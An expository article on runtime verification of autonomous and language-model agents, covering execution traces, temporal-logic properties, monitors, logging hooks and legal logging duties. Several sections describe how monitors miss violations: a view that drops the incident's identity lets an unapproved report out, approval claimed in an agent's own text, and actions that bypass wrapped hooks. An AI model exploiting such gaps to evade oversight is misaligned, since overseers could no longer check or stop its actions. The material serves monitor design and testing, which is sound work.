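# Runtime verification and execution traces for autonomous agents

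## What a trace, a specification and a monitor are

Runtime verification checks a computer system by examining what it does while it runs. One program records the steps of a run in order. Another compares the record with a requirement written in a formal language and reports whether the run violated the requirement. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines the field as the study and use of techniques for checking whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given correctness property. *Introduction to Runtime Verification* (Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues) traces the research community to a workshop that began in 2001. The field's methods apply to software, hardware, sensor networks and any other system with observable behaviour.

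That includes autonomous agents, which are programs and robots that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal. Their designers often cannot foresee what they will choose. In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart described software services as autonomous agents bound by contracts and judged it next to impossible to analyse the whole system before it runs.

### Events, states and traces

An execution trace is the record of a run. It consists of events, states, or both. An event is one recorded step, such as an action, a message, a call to a software tool or a change in the agent's beliefs. A state is what was true at one point in the run, such as what the agent believed, what values its variables had, where it was and which goals were still pending.

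Take an imaginary delivery robot in a hospital. Symbolic plans, which programmers wrote by hand, determine what it fetches and for whom. A navigator, a neural network that learned by trial and error, picks the way through the building. The doors have electronic locks, and a door controller grants access on request. One run leaves this trace:

| No. | Event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | goal(ward3) | The robot receives the goal of supplying ward 3 |
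| 1 | pickup(box) | The robot picks up a box |
| 2 | request(door7) | The robot requests access to door 7 |
| 3 | grant(door7) | The door controller grants it |
| 4 | enter(door7) | The robot goes through door 7 |
| 5 | enter(door9) | The robot goes through door 9 |
| 6 | deliver(box) | The robot delivers the box |

The box arrived, so the run looks successful if judged by its outcome. Only the trace shows that the robot went through door 9 without requesting permission or being granted it. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking agents built on language models, gives a similar example from software. An agent that answers questions about code runs twice from the same prompt and gives the same answer both times. In one run it searched and read a file before answering, while in the other it retrieved nothing.

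The table lists only events, whereas a fuller trace of the same run would include the robot's position and beliefs at every step. The table shows the order of events but not the time between them. The order is enough to check some requirements, but not one like "the robot reaches the ward within ten minutes".

The same kind of record has several names in the literature. *The Secret Life of Traces*, by Ancona, Daoui and colleagues, notes that what runtime verification calls a trace is an event log in process mining (the reconstruction of workflows from records) and an event sequence in data visualisation. In machine learning it is often called a trajectory or an episode. The definitions differ slightly. For instance, some definitions of an event sequence require a timestamp on every entry, while runtime verification often needs only the order. The paper calls an event a "changer" because it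 changes the state of the system, and pairs each changer with the state in which it occurred.

### Properties and specifications

In the mathematical sense, a property is the set of traces it allows. A specification is the text that describes this set. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish the two because several specifications can describe one property, and because a specification in an ambiguous language such as English may leave unclear which property its author meant. Much of the literature uses the words interchangeably.

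Three properties of the delivery robot, in plain words:

- P1: the robot enters no door before the door controller has granted access to that door.
- P2: after every pickup, a delivery eventually follows.
- P3: every delivery comes within a fixed number of events after its pickup, and a box still on board when the count runs out breaks the property.

Event 5 breaks P1 because the controller granted access to door 7 but never to door 9. The delivery comes five events after the pickup, so P3 holds only if the limit is at least five.

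Even these short sentences leave gaps. P1 does not specify whether one grant covers a single entry or every later entry through the same door. P3 depends on what counts as an event. If the robot's logger dropped requests and grants, the delivery would come three events after the pickup instead of five, and the robot would meet a limit of four without having acted any differently. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) makes the same point about language-model agents, where filtering out diagnostic events can make an old approval look recent, so a change to the filter can change the meaning of the property. Writing P1 in a formal language such as linear temporal logic, which has exact operators for "always", "eventually" and "until", would require the author to decide what a grant covers. Formalizing P3 would not settle which events to log, because a formula is checked against whatever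 list of events is supplied.

### Monitors and verdicts

The monitor is the program that does the checking. Leucker and Schallhart define it as a device that reads a finite trace and yields a verdict. In the simplest case the verdict is yes or no, and the monitor solves a standard problem in formal language theory by deciding whether a word (the trace) belongs to a language (the set of allowed traces). Most monitors for temporal properties need a third verdict, inconclusive, because the run is still in progress and later events may determine the verdict.

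A monitor can work online, taking in each event as it happens, or offline, on a recording. The core of the program can be the same in both settings. Ancona and colleagues describe one log that engineers can either stream to a monitor event by event or replay into it afterwards. The settings differ in what anyone can still do about a violation. As Ferrando points out, an offline verdict cannot prevent an effect that the recording already contains. By then, the robot has gone through door 9. An online verdict might come in time to stop it, provided that something holds the robot at the door while the monitor works.

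Offline checking makes it easier to compare monitors. Agents that run on language models may act differently from run to run, so a better result could come from a better monitor or a luckier run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by replaying recorded runs, so that every specification and monitor is tested on the same behaviour. However, a recorded run cannot show how the agent would have reacted to being stopped.

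### What model checking and testing can conclude instead

Runtime verification descends from model checking, in which a tool takes a mathematical model of the system and determines whether every possible run of the model satisfies the property. For the robot, engineers would have to model the building, the door controller, the plans and the navigator, and the model checker would then explore all the behaviour that this model permits. A positive answer would rule out violations of P1 on any route and any day, before the robot had moved.

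However, the answer holds for the model, and the real robot may differ from it. The computation required also grows quickly, because each component that the engineers add multiplies the number of combined states. Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, concede that in practice even clever symbolic methods cannot cope with this "state explosion" on very large systems. For agents, Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, adds that someone usually has to rewrite the agent in the model checker's own input language, at least partly by hand, and that nothing guarantees the rewritten agent matches the original.

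A monitor checks only the run that occurred, so it needs no model of the system and works on a black box. Deciding whether one trace belongs to a set is also computationally much easier than deciding whether all of a system's traces do. However, the monitor's verdict does not cover other runs. When a model checker finds that a model has returned to an earlier state, it has found a loop that the model can repeat for ever. If a monitor observes the robot twice in the same corridor with the same box, this does not establish such a loop because, as Leucker and Schallhart explain, the observed state usually leaves out most of the system's real state.

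Runtime verification is closer to testing, in which a tester chooses inputs, runs the system and compares the output with the expected output. Leucker and Schallhart describe two differences of emphasis. Testers usually write the check directly, whereas in runtime verification a tool generates the monitor from a specification. Testers also put effort into choosing good inputs, whereas a monitor checks whatever run occurs, which makes runtime verification a form of passive testing. If engineers leave the monitor in the finished product, the result is "testing forever", which Leucker and Schallhart call complete "in a certain sense". It is complete only in the narrow sense that a correct monitor with a full view of the run will catch each violation that a finite trace can show, and only after the violation has occurred.

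Suppose the robot passes model checking, testing and monitoring. Model checking shows that no run of the engineers' model breaks P1. Testing shows only that the runs they chose did not break it, and Costantini, following earlier work, regards testing as inherently incomplete because designers can hardly identify every critical scenario. Monitoring shows that the runs so far have not broken it. The model checking result is the strongest, but it depends on the model being correct. Leucker and Schallhart therefore recommend combining the methods. For example, a proof about the robot might assume that the door controller never unlocks a door without a request, and a monitor can check this assumption every day in the actual building.

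Checks during operation matter even more for agents that learn. Costantini argues that verification before deployment is insufficient when an agent can later acquire new knowledge or rules, or when other agents can join and leave the system freely. Repeating the verification after each episode of learning may be difficult or impossible. The earlier checks still have value, but they don't fully cover an agent that has changed since they were done.

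### Safety, liveness and the bad prefix

A monitor receives only the beginning of a run. The verdicts it can give depend on whether the property has a bad prefix, Kupferman and Vardi's term for a finite trace that no continuation can turn into an allowed one.

Events 0 to 5 of the robot's trace are a bad prefix for P1, because every trace that begins with them violates it. Even if the controller granted access to door 9 at event 7, the robot would still have entered before the grant. Events 0 to 4 are not a bad prefix, because the robot could still have gone on correctly from there, so the violation became final at event 5.

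A property is a safety property if every trace that violates it has a finite bad prefix. P1 is one, and so is a very similar example from Kupferman and Vardi, that every message received was previously sent. Informally, a safety property means that something bad never happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) specifies that the bad thing must be irremediable and must happen at an identifiable point.

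A liveness property, by contrast, says that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider define it as a property that any finite trace can still be extended to satisfy. P2 is a liveness property of a kind they call "leads-to", where every event of one type eventually leads to an event of another. If the robot had wandered the corridors for a thousand events with the box on board, it could still have delivered it at event 1,001, so no monitor can report a violation of P2 while the run continues. A monitor can't report permanent satisfaction either, because after the delivery at event 6 the robot may pick up another box, which it must then deliver.

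P3 resembles P2, but a finite trace can violate it. With a limit of four events, the trace would already be a bad prefix at event 5, the fourth event after the pickup, because no delivery had occurred. P3 is stricter than P2 but much easier to monitor. Replacing "eventually" with a realistic deadline makes violations detectable, but the deadline is hard to choose, since a tight one would flag as a violation a robot merely waiting for a stretcher to pass.

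A monitor can report that the robot has broken P1, but as long as the robot has not, the correct verdict is inconclusive, because the next event may be an entry without a grant. Ferrando warns that a trace does not necessarily satisfy a property just because it is not a bad prefix. Some properties do allow a final positive verdict. Leucker and Schallhart give the example of a property that forbids anything bad before a program calls its start-up function. If nothing bad has happened by the time the program makes that call, the property holds whatever follows.

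Many requirements, such as "the robot obeys P1 and P2", combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so someone writing a specification can separate the two. A monitor can catch violations of the safety property, but the liveness property needs a deadline, a proof or a willingness to wait.

### BDI agents, learned policies, language models and hybrids

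The definitions so far fit any system. What a trace can contain depends on how the agent works inside.

Programmers give a BDI agent explicit beliefs, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has adopted). The model is based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of human practical reasoning. In AgentSpeak(L), a programming language for such agents, a plan has a trigger (the event that makes the plan relevant), a context (a condition on the agent's current beliefs) and a body (what to do). The delivery robot might have a plan whose trigger is a new goal to supply a ward. The plan's context is that the box is in the storeroom, and its body is to pick up the box, request the door and deliver. All of this is text, so a logger can record which belief changed, which goal arrived and which plan the agent selected.

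A learned policy has no such text. It is a function from states to actions, often a neural network, trained over many trials with a numerical reward. Its trace is typically a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The network's parameters are also available, but people can't read them as reasons for the policy's actions.

Agents driven by language models are the newest kind. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes them as systems in which a large language model selects and sequences tool calls, sub-tasks or robotic actions. These agents' traces hold calls to the model, calls to tools with the results, and messages to other agents. The traces contain a lot of plausible prose, but Ferrando notes that a model's statement that an action has approval is not evidence of approval. This matters for any property like P1, where the grant has to come from the system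 that issues grants, just as event 3 comes from the door controller.

Hybrid agents combine symbolic rules or plans with learned components. Ancona and colleagues built a prototype in which a BDI agent navigates a simulated office. A neural network chooses the next area to move to, and the agent's symbolic beliefs about which areas are adjacent limit the choice to possible moves. The delivery robot is also a hybrid. Its plan requested door 7, but its navigator took it through door 9. P1 applies to the whole robot, so the monitor's verdict is the same whichever component was at fault.

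## What one trace must record to serve checking, explanation and learning

A monitor can detect from the seven events in the delivery robot's trace that the robot broke P1. An engineer who wants to know why the navigator chose door 9 also needs to know, for example, where the robot was at the time and which other routes were open to it. Retraining the navigator requires the same positions and a reward for each move. Ancona and colleagues propose a single trace that contains enough information for all three purposes, with the monitor, the explainer and the learner each receiving the part they use. Separate logs for each purpose would overlap and might be inconsistent.

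### The NOVAE trace

The design is called NOVAE, for "Neuro-symbOlic agents that Verify, leArn and Explain". A NOVAE trace has this form:

⟨run event, [(state₀, event₀), (state₁, event₁), …, (stateₙ, eventₙ)], final state⟩

The run event starts the execution. For a BDI agent it is the initial set of goals, and for a language model it is the first prompt. Each pair then records an event and the state in which it occurred. The final state is recorded separately because no event followed it. For the delivery robot, the run event would be goal(ward3). The first pair would contain the robot's position and beliefs in the storeroom and the event pickup(box). The last pair would contain deliver(box), and in the final state the robot would be in ward 3, carrying nothing.

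The definition allows an event to have more than one possible result. It gives a set of possible next states for each state and event, and each recorded state must belong to the set given by the preceding state and event. For example, a robot that starts a move may arrive, or it may get stuck behind a bed.

A state's contents depend on the agent. For an AgentSpeak(L) agent, the state includes the current beliefs and plans, the progress of the intentions, and the queues of unhandled events and messages. Ancona and colleagues also apply the definition to a language model that reasons step by step. Its state is the network's neurons and parameters, or some subset of them, and they concede that nobody can inspect it. The definition still fits because NOVAE allows a trace to omit its states or its events, but in practice the model's trace is a list of events.

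NOVAE records changes to the system under analysis, and changes to its surroundings only when they also alter that system. If the system is the robot alone, a grant enters the trace when the robot receives it, but if the system includes the door controller, the grant enters when the controller issues it. A grant lost in transit would appear only in the second trace, so whoever sets up the logger has to decide which trace P1 is about.

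Each program then receives its own projection, the part of the full trace that it uses. In NOVAE, a monitor receives only events. An explainer receives events and states, because the question "why did you do that?" is about an action, and the answer usually refers to what the agent believed when it acted. A reinforcement learner, which improves a policy by trial and error, receives only states, each with a reward, because it selects the actions itself. This works only while the learner is connected to the running agent; to learn from a recording, it also needs the actions.

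### A cleaning robot's log

Ancona and colleagues built a logger for Jason, an interpreter for AgentSpeak(L). In each reasoning cycle, a Jason agent takes in perceptions, turns the changes into events, selects an event and looks for plans that the event triggers. The logger extends two of Jason's classes, the one that makes the agent's choices and the one that organises the cycle. The extended classes record perceptions, pending events, options, intentions and every selection.

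The example agent is a robot, r1, which searches a grid for garbage and carries it to another robot, r2, for burning. In the third cycle the logger wrote twenty lines:

| Lines | Content |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | Beliefs: r1 is at (0,0) and r2 at (1,1), with a rule that r1 is "at" a thing if the two share coordinates |
| 6–10 | Plans, including one for a square without garbage and one for a square with garbage |
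| 11 | Perceptions: r1 is at (1,0), r2 is at (1,1), and there is garbage where r1 stands |
| 12–15 | Two events are pending, r1's new position and the garbage; Jason selects the new position and looks for relevant plans |
| 16–19 | Jason selects the garbage event and looks for relevant plans |
| 20 | The cycle ends |

For an explanation, the state is the beliefs and plans in lines 1 to 10, and the event is +pos(r1,1,0), the belief change that records the new position. For monitoring, Ancona and colleagues keep only +pos(r1,1,0). For learning, the state would be a numerical encoding of the beliefs, and the event would be the action that a trained network selects.

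A trace that keeps only changes of position is enough to check a property about where r1 goes. Checking a property such as "r1 picks up any garbage it finds" also requires the event +garbage(r1). Depending on the property, Ancona and colleagues' monitoring projection can retain perceptions, messages, actions on the environment, and internal steps such as adopting a goal.

NOVAE so far exists only as separate prototypes, one of which is the logger. The explainer, for instance, reads a version of the cleaning robot's trace that the team translated by hand into the logic language Prolog. Nobody has yet fed one trace to a monitor, an explainer and a learner together. Ancona and colleagues report no empirical test and leave it to a future integrated version, so the claim that one trace can serve all these uses currently rests on an argument about design.

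Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025), in *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, built a system that uses one trace store for both explanation and checking. Its goal-based agents record every decision in the store, including what triggered it, which beliefs the agent consulted, what criteria it applied and what it then did. When a user asks why an agent that wanted coffee chose the kitchen, an explainer queries the store and returns the agent's beliefs at that moment (no money, a staff card available, a colleague out of the office) and the requirement that the choice followed. A monitoring module uses the same traces to look for inappropriate behaviour. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the system detected a range of errors they had planted, but their three-page abstract gives no counts and does not cover learning.

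### When a projection keeps enough

A projection is useful because it leaves things out, and dangerous for the same reason. Ferrando gives an exact condition for when the omission is harmless. Let H be the set of traces that can occur in a given deployment. For a trace τ, let b(τ) be the correct answer to the question that the monitor has to settle, and let view(τ) be what the monitor receives after the software has selected fields and converted them to the monitor's input format. The view is sufficient if, for all τ and τ′ in H,

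view(τ) = view(τ′) implies b(τ) = b(τ′).

In words, if two traces look the same to the monitor, the property must have the same answer on both. An exact monitor that uses only the view exists if and only if this holds. The proof takes two lines:

- If some function of the view always gives the correct answer, then traces with equal views have equal answers.
- Conversely, if the condition holds, let the monitor answer each view with b(τ) for any trace τ that produces it; the condition guarantees that the choice of τ makes no difference.

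The condition depends on the deployment because H does. In a hospital with a single robot, for example, events need not include the robot's name. The condition also depends on the question. A view that is enough to recognise bad prefixes may not be enough to distinguish "satisfied" from "inconclusive", which is necessary for giving all three verdicts. Because the condition concerns only information, it guarantees that a correct monitor exists but doesn't show how to build one.

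Ferrando gives the example of an agent that handles computer incidents and needs approval before it acts. The monitor can receive a true-or-false value instead of the credential behind an approval, provided that a trusted program checked the credential and tied the approval to the right incident. But if the property restricts where the agent may send a report, removing the destination leaves the monitor with too little information to check the property, unless the software replaces the destination with an adequate classification.

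The proof also applies to recipients other than monitors. Suppose the delivery robot's navigator takes door 9 twice, once because a bed blocked the way to door 7 and once because it was trying a random move during training. The events are identical but the correct explanations differ, so an explainer that receives only events cannot be right both times.

The same reasoning applies to the logger, which also maps many possible runs to one log. If two runs leave identical logs, no later projection can separate them. A log that serves checking, explanation and learning must therefore distinguish every pair of runs that any of the three needs to tell apart. The projection for each use can then discard whatever that use does not need.

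A large log can still fail this test. Nguyen and Tran (2026), in *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime*, studied a system in which a separate verifier decides whether to accept an agent's claim that it has finished a task. Of 1,800 verifications with a known outcome, 1,791 succeeded. However, the released records contain no matching count of tasks, so readers cannot calculate what share of all tasks went through verification.

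### What happens when the log drops the task's identity

With two robots in the hospital, the controller could grant door 9 to one and the other could go through. If the events record the door but not the robot, the trace is a grant followed by an entry, the same as if one robot had behaved correctly.

Ferrando tested the software equivalent with an agent that handles security incidents and must get approval for an incident before sending out a report about it. The approval tool runs inside LangGraph, a framework for building agents as graphs of steps. The agent calls the reporting tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. One monitor checks that approval came first, and another inspects the report's destination and text.

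The test consists of seven scripted paths, which together contain eight requests to send a report. Two are legitimate. The other six have no approval, an approval for a different incident, an approval that exists only as a claim in the report's own text fields, a forbidden destination or, in two cases, secret content. Ferrando ran all the paths under three configurations:

| What the approval monitor receives | Unsafe reports sent (of 6) | Legitimate reports blocked (of 2) |
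|---|---|---|
| Events from LangGraph and MCP, separated by incident | 0 | 0 |
| The same events without the incident's identity | 1 | 0 |
| Events from MCP only, separated by incident | 0 | 2 |

When the approval monitor's view omitted the incident's identity, the monitor accepted approval for incident A as approval for incident B, and the report was sent. The monitor had received the same history as if both steps had concerned A, which is a direct counterexample to the sufficiency condition. When the view contained only MCP events, it included no approvals, so the monitor could not distinguish an approved report from an unapproved one and blocked both. Rejecting everything ambiguous can make a monitor with an insufficient view safe, but it also blocks legitimate work.

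The six paths show that this failure can happen in working software and that a single missing field is enough to cause it. The rate of one failure in six does not estimate how often it would happen in practice, because Ferrando wrote the paths to exercise these cases, no language model chose the actions, and only the path that failed contained a mismatched approval.

### Whether monitors can do without states

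Ancona and colleagues argue that a monitor does not need states, because runtime verification compares observed events with expected ones. Under Ferrando's condition, this holds for a property only if no two possible runs have the same events but differ in whether they satisfy the property. P1 meets this condition as long as each event names its door and robot, because P1 refers only to grants and entries.

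The cleaning robot is a counterexample. Suppose r1 may drop garbage only where r2 stands, and an engineer attaches a monitor at the third cycle. The robot r1 then moves to (1,0) and drops the garbage there. This breaks the rule if r2 is at (1,1), as in the log, but would comply if r2 had been at (1,0) all along. The events are the same in both cases, because r2 has not moved and Jason generates no event for an unchanged belief. The log lists r2's position among the perceptions in line 11 but not among the pending events in line 12.

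The engineer can repair this by passing r2's position to the monitor at startup, or by having the logger write that position into every drop event. Working out later states from a known starting state can be unreliable, because NOVAE allows one event to have several possible results. A monitor that counted the commands sent to a robot with slipping wheels, for example, would soon have the wrong position. The Jason log avoids this problem because +pos(r1,1,0) records where r1 perceives itself to be, not just that it tried to move.

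NOVAE's claim therefore holds when the events contain enough of the state. BDI agents meet this condition easily, since the interpreter already turns changes of belief into events. It is harder to meet for a learned navigator, whose speed and distance from people vary continuously with no event to mark each change. Even for symbolic agents, some requirements refer directly to what the agent believed. In Rodriguez and colleagues' example, the kitchen plan must be applicable if the agent believes a staff card is available when it adopts the goal of getting coffee. Their logger writes the relevant beliefs into each decision record, so the monitor can check this requirement.

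Whether data counts as an event or a state depends partly on where the logger puts it. Ferrando's events have an open field that can hold any data, including parts of the state. At each step, a monitor for linear temporal logic receives the set of atomic propositions that are true, and these may describe the agent's latest action or the state when it acted.

### Where to place the logging hooks

A hook is a piece of code that writes to the log when the program reaches a certain point. The delivery robot's navigator, not its plan, chose door 9. A logger hooked only into the plans would therefore miss event 5, and the trace would contain no violation of P1. A hook on the motors or the door's sensor would record the robot's entry whichever component caused it.

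A common way to trace agents driven by language models is to wrap their functions. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that replaces each public method of an agent with a version that writes a start event, calls the original and then writes a completion or an error. The agent's code does not need to change, but an action that bypasses the wrapped methods leaves no such entry. The package also adds hooks to common libraries for web requests and databases to cover more of the routes by which an agent affects the outside world.

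*MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026), a Cisco framework for multi-agent systems, builds the hooks into the runtime itself. Every tool call, model request, delegation to another agent and permission decision crosses a fixed interface, and the runtime records an ordered event at each crossing. It also rejects tools that the system's specification does not declare. This closes many of the gaps that wrapping leaves, but it requires running the agents on that runtime and declaring everything in advance.

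Ferrando's AgenticRV, an enforcement system, can attach to existing frameworks through hooks. Some hooks only observe, while others hold an operation until the monitors return a verdict. Only hooks that hold an operation make it possible to stop it. In LangGraph, AgenticRV can hold a call to a guarded tool, but it can only observe the start and end of a node (one step in the agent's graph). It can also hold a request to a remote agent, but it cannot observe or control what that agent then does internally.

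Ordinary implementation choices can leave events out of a trace. AgenticRV obtains model-call events only from components that support LangGraph's callbacks. In Ferrando's demonstration with a language model, the program contacted the model directly over HTTP, so the trace contains no model-call events. The property being checked did not depend on those events, but an explainer would have needed them.

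A hook should also record an attempt separately from its effect. If a monitor blocks a request, the audit record should include the request even though the action never happened. If the log used one entry for both, a reader could conclude that the action took place. AgentTrace's start and completion events make this distinction, as do Ferrando's.

### Order, clocks and identifiers

All twenty lines of the cleaning robot's log have the same timestamp, 12:05:25, so only their position in the file preserves their true order. Ferrando likewise defines a trace's order as the order in which events are delivered, whatever their timestamps, and the software numbers events as they arrive at a central point.

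When several machines contribute to a trace, sorting events by timestamp or by arrival can put them in the wrong order. Suppose the door controller's clock runs two seconds fast and the robot goes through door 7 one second after the grant. If the monitor sorts by timestamp, the robot appears to go through before the grant, and the monitor reports a violation of P1 that never occurred. Sorting by arrival causes the same false alarm if the network delays the controller's record by more than a second. The robot could avoid both problems by logging when it receives the grant, since its own log has a single order. That record would need an identifier from the controller so that the monitor can confirm that the grant is real. Ferrando assumes a central event layer and leaves clock synchronisation and the reconstruction of distributed traces out of the model.

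A trace also needs identifiers that connect its entries. In AgentTrace, each event has an identifier for the whole trace and one for its span, which is the record of a single operation from start to finish. Spans can nest, so a database query can appear inside the agent's step that caused it. Nesting doesn't establish which of two operations came first if they ran in parallel on different machines.

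Ferrando's test depended on identifying the task, which neither identifier necessarily does. A conversation identifier may not either, because an employee could deal with incidents A and B in one conversation. In Ferrando's set-up, the application attaches the incident's identity before it starts the agent, and every nested call inherits it. If the identity were added afterwards, someone would have to work out which approval went with which report, which is what the monitor is supposed to check.

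### What existing standards record and omit

Many software teams, like Rodriguez and colleagues, already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, an open-source framework for recording what software does. Its conventions for generative AI standardize the names of fields that describe model calls and agents. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a record of an agent's invocation should include the agent's name, identifier and version, the conversation, and the model requested, where these are available. The conventions also recommend recording token counts and sampling settings.

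A trace includes the messages to and from the model, its system instructions and the definitions of its tools only if the developer opts in. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also makes the retrieval query and the list of retrieved documents opt-in. A default trace can therefore show that an agent searched a certain database without showing the query or the results. That is enough to check that a search preceded an answer, but not to explain the answer. The agent spans also have no fields for beliefs, goals or plans, so Rodriguez and colleagues had to write their own conventions for recording the trigger, beliefs and criteria behind each decision.

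These conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry has moved its generative-AI conventions to a separate repository, according to its *Moved* notice. The move took place in June 2026, and the new repository had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post on the website of the vendor TrueFoundry. Some of the field names that teams build monitors on will probably change.

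PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing where data came from, has three core classes: entities (data), activities (processes) and agents (the people or software responsible). Relations between them, such as an activity that "used" one entity and "generated" another, form a graph of dependencies. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV to agents built on language models by adding classes for prompts, models, model calls, tool runs and responses. Each response can be traced back to a model call, then to the call's prompt and the data behind that prompt.

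The example is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. After each layer, a physics model scores the possible settings for the next one, and an agent asks a language model which to choose. Each choice influences the next, so one hallucinated answer could affect the rest of a part with thousands of layers. With the graph, an engineer can trace a bad layer back to the prompt and sensor data behind it, or trace a bad answer forward to every later layer it affected. The evaluation is preliminary, and the live link from the printer's sensors to the simulation was still under development. The implementation records only an identifier and a name for each agent. The design has room for the version history of models and tools, but an engineer using the current software could not tell from the agent's entry that someone had changed its tools between two prints.

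A graph of this kind suits explanation better than monitoring. Its dependencies show that a response came after its prompt, but not which of two unconnected calls came first, and P1 is a property about order. A dependency also doesn't establish that one item justifies another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what happened in a run, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. A false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. If the graph uses the same kind of edge for influence and support, an auditor may mistake the cause for a justification.

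AgentTrace covers more kinds of event than the default OpenTelemetry fields. It records method calls, the model's prompts, answers and written reasoning, and contacts with external systems, using a shared set of identifiers and timestamps. However, it stores the arguments and results of method calls as summaries, which may include only details such as the number of arguments and the type of the result. If the delivery robot's logger did the same, entering door 7 and entering door 9 could both appear as a call to "enter" with one argument, and no monitor could check P1. AlSayyad and colleagues call AgentTrace the first open standard for structured agent logging and describe its overhead as minimal, but they report no measurements.

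### The cost of recording more

Recording everything would be simplest, but the log would grow quickly because an agent typically sends its whole chat history to the model with every call. A logger that stores each full input stores the early messages again and again. If each of 100 calls adds 2 kilobytes to the history, the log contains 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10,100 kilobytes, of which only 200 are distinct text. Storing each message once and referring to it by an identifier avoids the repetition. Souza and colleagues similarly keep large data files elsewhere and put pointers to them in the graph.

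The time overhead is smaller. Ferrando measured it on a laptop-class processor with monitors that return an answer immediately. Writing audit entries to a file added 76 to 86 microseconds per operation. For an event with 256 kibibytes of data, passing on only the header fields added 134 microseconds compared with ignoring the event, and passing on everything added 246. Computing a hash, a short fingerprint used to check later whether the data changed, added 751 because the program has to read all of the data. These figures exclude network delays and the monitors' own computation. The added time is negligible next to a language model call, which often takes seconds, but a robot's control loop might tolerate less delay.

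Privacy is harder to protect. OpenTelemetry warns that recorded messages are likely to contain personal information, which is one reason to leave them out by default. Projections help by limiting which fields each monitor receives. In Ferrando's incident-response example, the monitor that checks approvals has access to 17 fields, and the configuration explicitly withholds four fields of raw data. The monitor that looks for secrets in reports must receive the full text, because a hash would not show whether it contained a password. Projection does not protect the full log, and Ferrando notes that it cannot confine malicious code running in the same process as the logger.

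A log that may serve as evidence also needs protection against alteration. AgentTrace only appends to its files, but someone with disk access could still edit them. Wang and colleagues found few works that reported tamper-evident traces, in which any later change is detectable. They reviewed a curated selection, so counterexamples may exist, and they caution that much of the work on agent observability has not been peer reviewed.

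### The legal duty to keep logs

The European Union will soon require logging for some of these systems. Under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* states that this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for systems whose uses Annex III lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers products already subject to EU safety law.

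The article specifies the purposes of logs but not their format. Logs must make it possible to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification. They must also make it possible to monitor the product after its sale, and for the organisations that use it to monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For everything else, the provider has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not mention beliefs, internal states or the reasons for a decision, and it does not require anyone to check the log against a formal specification.

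*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors will not be enough to comply where people and AI systems share the work. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles, poor delegation or nominal human oversight, none of which a list of system events shows. Article 12 only partly supports this argument. The only person it requires a log to identify is the one who verifies a biometric match, but its general requirement to record events relevant to identifying risk could cover a supervisor approving an agent's request without reading it.

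## Writing the property to be checked

Once the log holds the right events, someone has to define which sequences of them are acceptable. P1 forbids the delivery robot from entering a door before the door controller has granted access to it. Defining P1 includes deciding what a grant covers. There are several formal languages for writing these definitions because each extra feature, such as clocks or variables, lets authors express more but requires more from the log and the monitor.

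### Linear temporal logic

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) for reasoning about programs in 1977. Its formulas start from atomic propositions, which are true or false at each step of a trace. For example, enter9 is true when the robot enters door 9. The usual connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then") combine them, and temporal operators relate one step to others. Pnueli's operators look forward, and later versions of the logic add operators that look back:

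| Operator | Holds at a step if |
|---|---|
| X φ (next) | φ holds at the following step |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at this step or a later one |
| G φ (always) | φ holds at this step and all later ones |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at this step or a later one, and φ holds at every step before that |
| Y φ (previous) | φ held at the preceding step |
| O φ (once) | φ holds at this step or held at an earlier one |
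| φ S ψ (since) | ψ holds at this step or held at an earlier one, and φ has held at every step after that |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the trace's first step. P2, that a delivery follows every pickup, becomes

G(pickup → F deliver).

P1 is harder to write because U ("until") requires its second condition to occur eventually. For door 9, ¬enter9 U grant9 ("no entry until a grant") would be broken by a robot that never goes near the door and so never gets a grant. The property's author has to add that case: (¬enter9 U grant9) ∨ G ¬enter9. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives a refund rule of the stricter kind, which forbids refunds before an approval and also requires an approval to occur, so a session in which the customer only asks about opening hours would break it.

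The past-time operators avoid this problem. P1 for door 9 is then

G(enter9 → O grant9),

which lets one grant cover all later entries. If each entry needs its own grant, the formula is

G(enter9 → Y(¬enter9 S grant9)),

meaning that the robot has not entered door 9 since the last grant. Both formulas fail at event 5 of the robot's trace, because no grant for door 9 precedes it. They differ only for a robot that goes through door 9 twice on one grant. Past-time operators suit permissions because the answer at each step depends only on what has already happened. P2 cannot take this form, because no amount of history shows that a delivery will come.

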